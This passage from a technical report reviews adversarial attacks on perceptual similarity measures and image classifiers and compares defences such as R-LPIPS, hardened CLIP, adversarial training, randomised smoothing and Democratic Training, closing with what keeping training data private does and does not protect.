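A defender who has the clean original still can't fully trust the similarity score, because attackers can perturb an image to mislead the measure. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. In every set, all the people asked had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then perturbed that copy until the measure ranked it as the more distant one.

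The attacks reversed some of the rankings of every measure tested. The table shows how often they succeeded when the measure's original ranking agreed with people's. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by just under 4 grey levels at most. DISTS is a learned measure that compares structure and texture.

| Measure | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
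| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible, without formally testing this with viewers. A reversal also does not always mean the measure failed badly, since the two copies may have had nearly equal scores before the attack.

They also tried an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. They computed the attack for LPIPS and applied the results to other measures. It reversed PIM's ranking in 31% of the cases PIM had originally ranked correctly, although others had found PIM robust to small shifts. The figure for a shift-tolerant version of LPIPS was only 4%. A defender who chooses a shift-tolerant measure to avoid false alarms from movement should test it against this kind of attack.

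These attacks make similar images appear different, which would help someone upload a protected photograph without a copyright filter recognising it. Someone trying to pass the screen imagined in TrISec needs the reverse, a visibly damaged image that scores well. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) study attacks of this second kind, in which a small perturbation raises a distorted image's quality score. They trained a full-reference measure on such attacks. Under attacks not used in training, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 without this defence.

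Other attempts to make similarity measures more robust have had mixed results. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the weights of LPIPS on perturbed images. Averaged over six types of distortion, ordinary LPIPS's score for agreement with people fell from 69.8% on clean images to 59.9% when PGD perturbed one of the distorted copies with a budget of 8/255. R-LPIPS scored 69.2% and 62.4% in the same tests, so retraining recovered only about a quarter of what LPIPS had lost.

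In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained the whole image network instead. They tested DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, on pairs of images that differed in features such as pose, colour or the number of objects. DINO picked the same image as people in 90.2% of cases, but in 1.1% after an attack with a budget of 4/255. The retrained version agreed with people in 90.9% of cases before the attack and 72.2% after it.

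On small image patches with distortions such as noise and blur, the hardened version's accuracy fell under attack from 74.4% to 23.7%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack still reversed most of the correct choices. These patches are closer to what a screen for adversarial noise has to judge. The hardened measures may be more useful for recognising content. In a test that looked for unsafe pictures by comparing uploads with known images, a hardened version of CLIP, another image network, was 75% accurate under attack at 8/255, while its competitors stayed below 40%.

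### Training the network to resist perturbations

A defender can instead make the classifier harder to fool, whether or not anyone can see the noise. Adversarial training has held up better against informed attackers than detection has. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as robust in practice but says it scales poorly to large models, usually lowers accuracy on clean images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Its protection can also end abruptly just beyond the training budget. When Xu and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 14.8% at 0.4.

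Randomised smoothing combines the network's answers on many noisy copies of an image. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that perturbations below a certain size won't change the combined answer, but that size is usually too small to cover every perturbation people fail to notice. Processing the copies also takes a lot of computation.

Sun, Sun and Zhao developed Democratic Training specifically against universal perturbations. They had found that such perturbations lower the entropy in a network's deep layers, because a few neurons dominate. The defender takes clean images and perturbs each one to lower this entropy. The defender then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

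α · loss(low-entropy image) + (1 − α) · loss(clean image)

where α balances protection against clean accuracy. The defender does not have to compute any universal perturbations or know which class the attacker wants.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven networks. On average, it reduced the success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points, and the adjustment took 19 minutes. After the adjustment, four other ways of making universal perturbations, including one that changes only 2% of the image, also had average success rates below 3%.

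Adversarial training with the same number of steps was less effective, leaving the attack with a success rate of 45.5% and reducing clean accuracy by 16.8 points. TRADES, a well-known variant, did much better, with a success rate of 2.2% and 81.6% accuracy on perturbed images, though it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. The TRADES figures are probably for the CIFAR-10 network alone, whose clean accuracy would fall from 93% to 82%. The text implies that they are an average over six networks, but accuracy would then be higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. On the CIFAR-10 network, Democratic Training reached 86.0% on perturbed images and lost only 3 points on clean ones.

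The method needs labelled clean images, but no more than 5% of the size of the training set, or about 64,000 images for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues say the defender can collect these or get them from the developer. Their experiments used part of the training set, so images from elsewhere may work less well.

The before-and-after figures appear to come from the same perturbations, which were made for the original networks. An attacker with the adjusted weights could compute new perturbations, and an assessor should do the same. The method may also offer little protection against PGD or TrISec, since a perturbation made for one image does not necessarily dominate the network's response.

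### What keeping the training data private protects

Withholding the training images does not protect a published model from FGSM, PGD or TrISec, because these attacks do not use them. It can weaken universal perturbations, but photographs from other sources often work almost as well. Withholding the weights too gives more protection, because the attacker then has to rely on a surrogate trained on other images.

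Developers may have other good reasons to keep the data private, such as patients' privacy, copyright or the cost of collecting it, but published weights can still reveal some of what the network learned. Croce and colleagues started from written descriptions and used a hardened version of CLIP to generate images of famous people and paintings that the model had memorised.

Controlling who can change the training set also helps prevent poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered images before training. This control matters more than keeping the set secret. If a developer collects pictures from the public web, an attacker can alter some of them before the developer downloads them.

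Keeping the training data secret also makes defence harder for anyone who uses the published model. Adversarial training and Democratic Training both need suitable clean images, so a hospital that downloads a model without its data has to find and label its own. The developer could release a small sample for this purpose, but attackers could use the same sample to make stronger universal perturbations.
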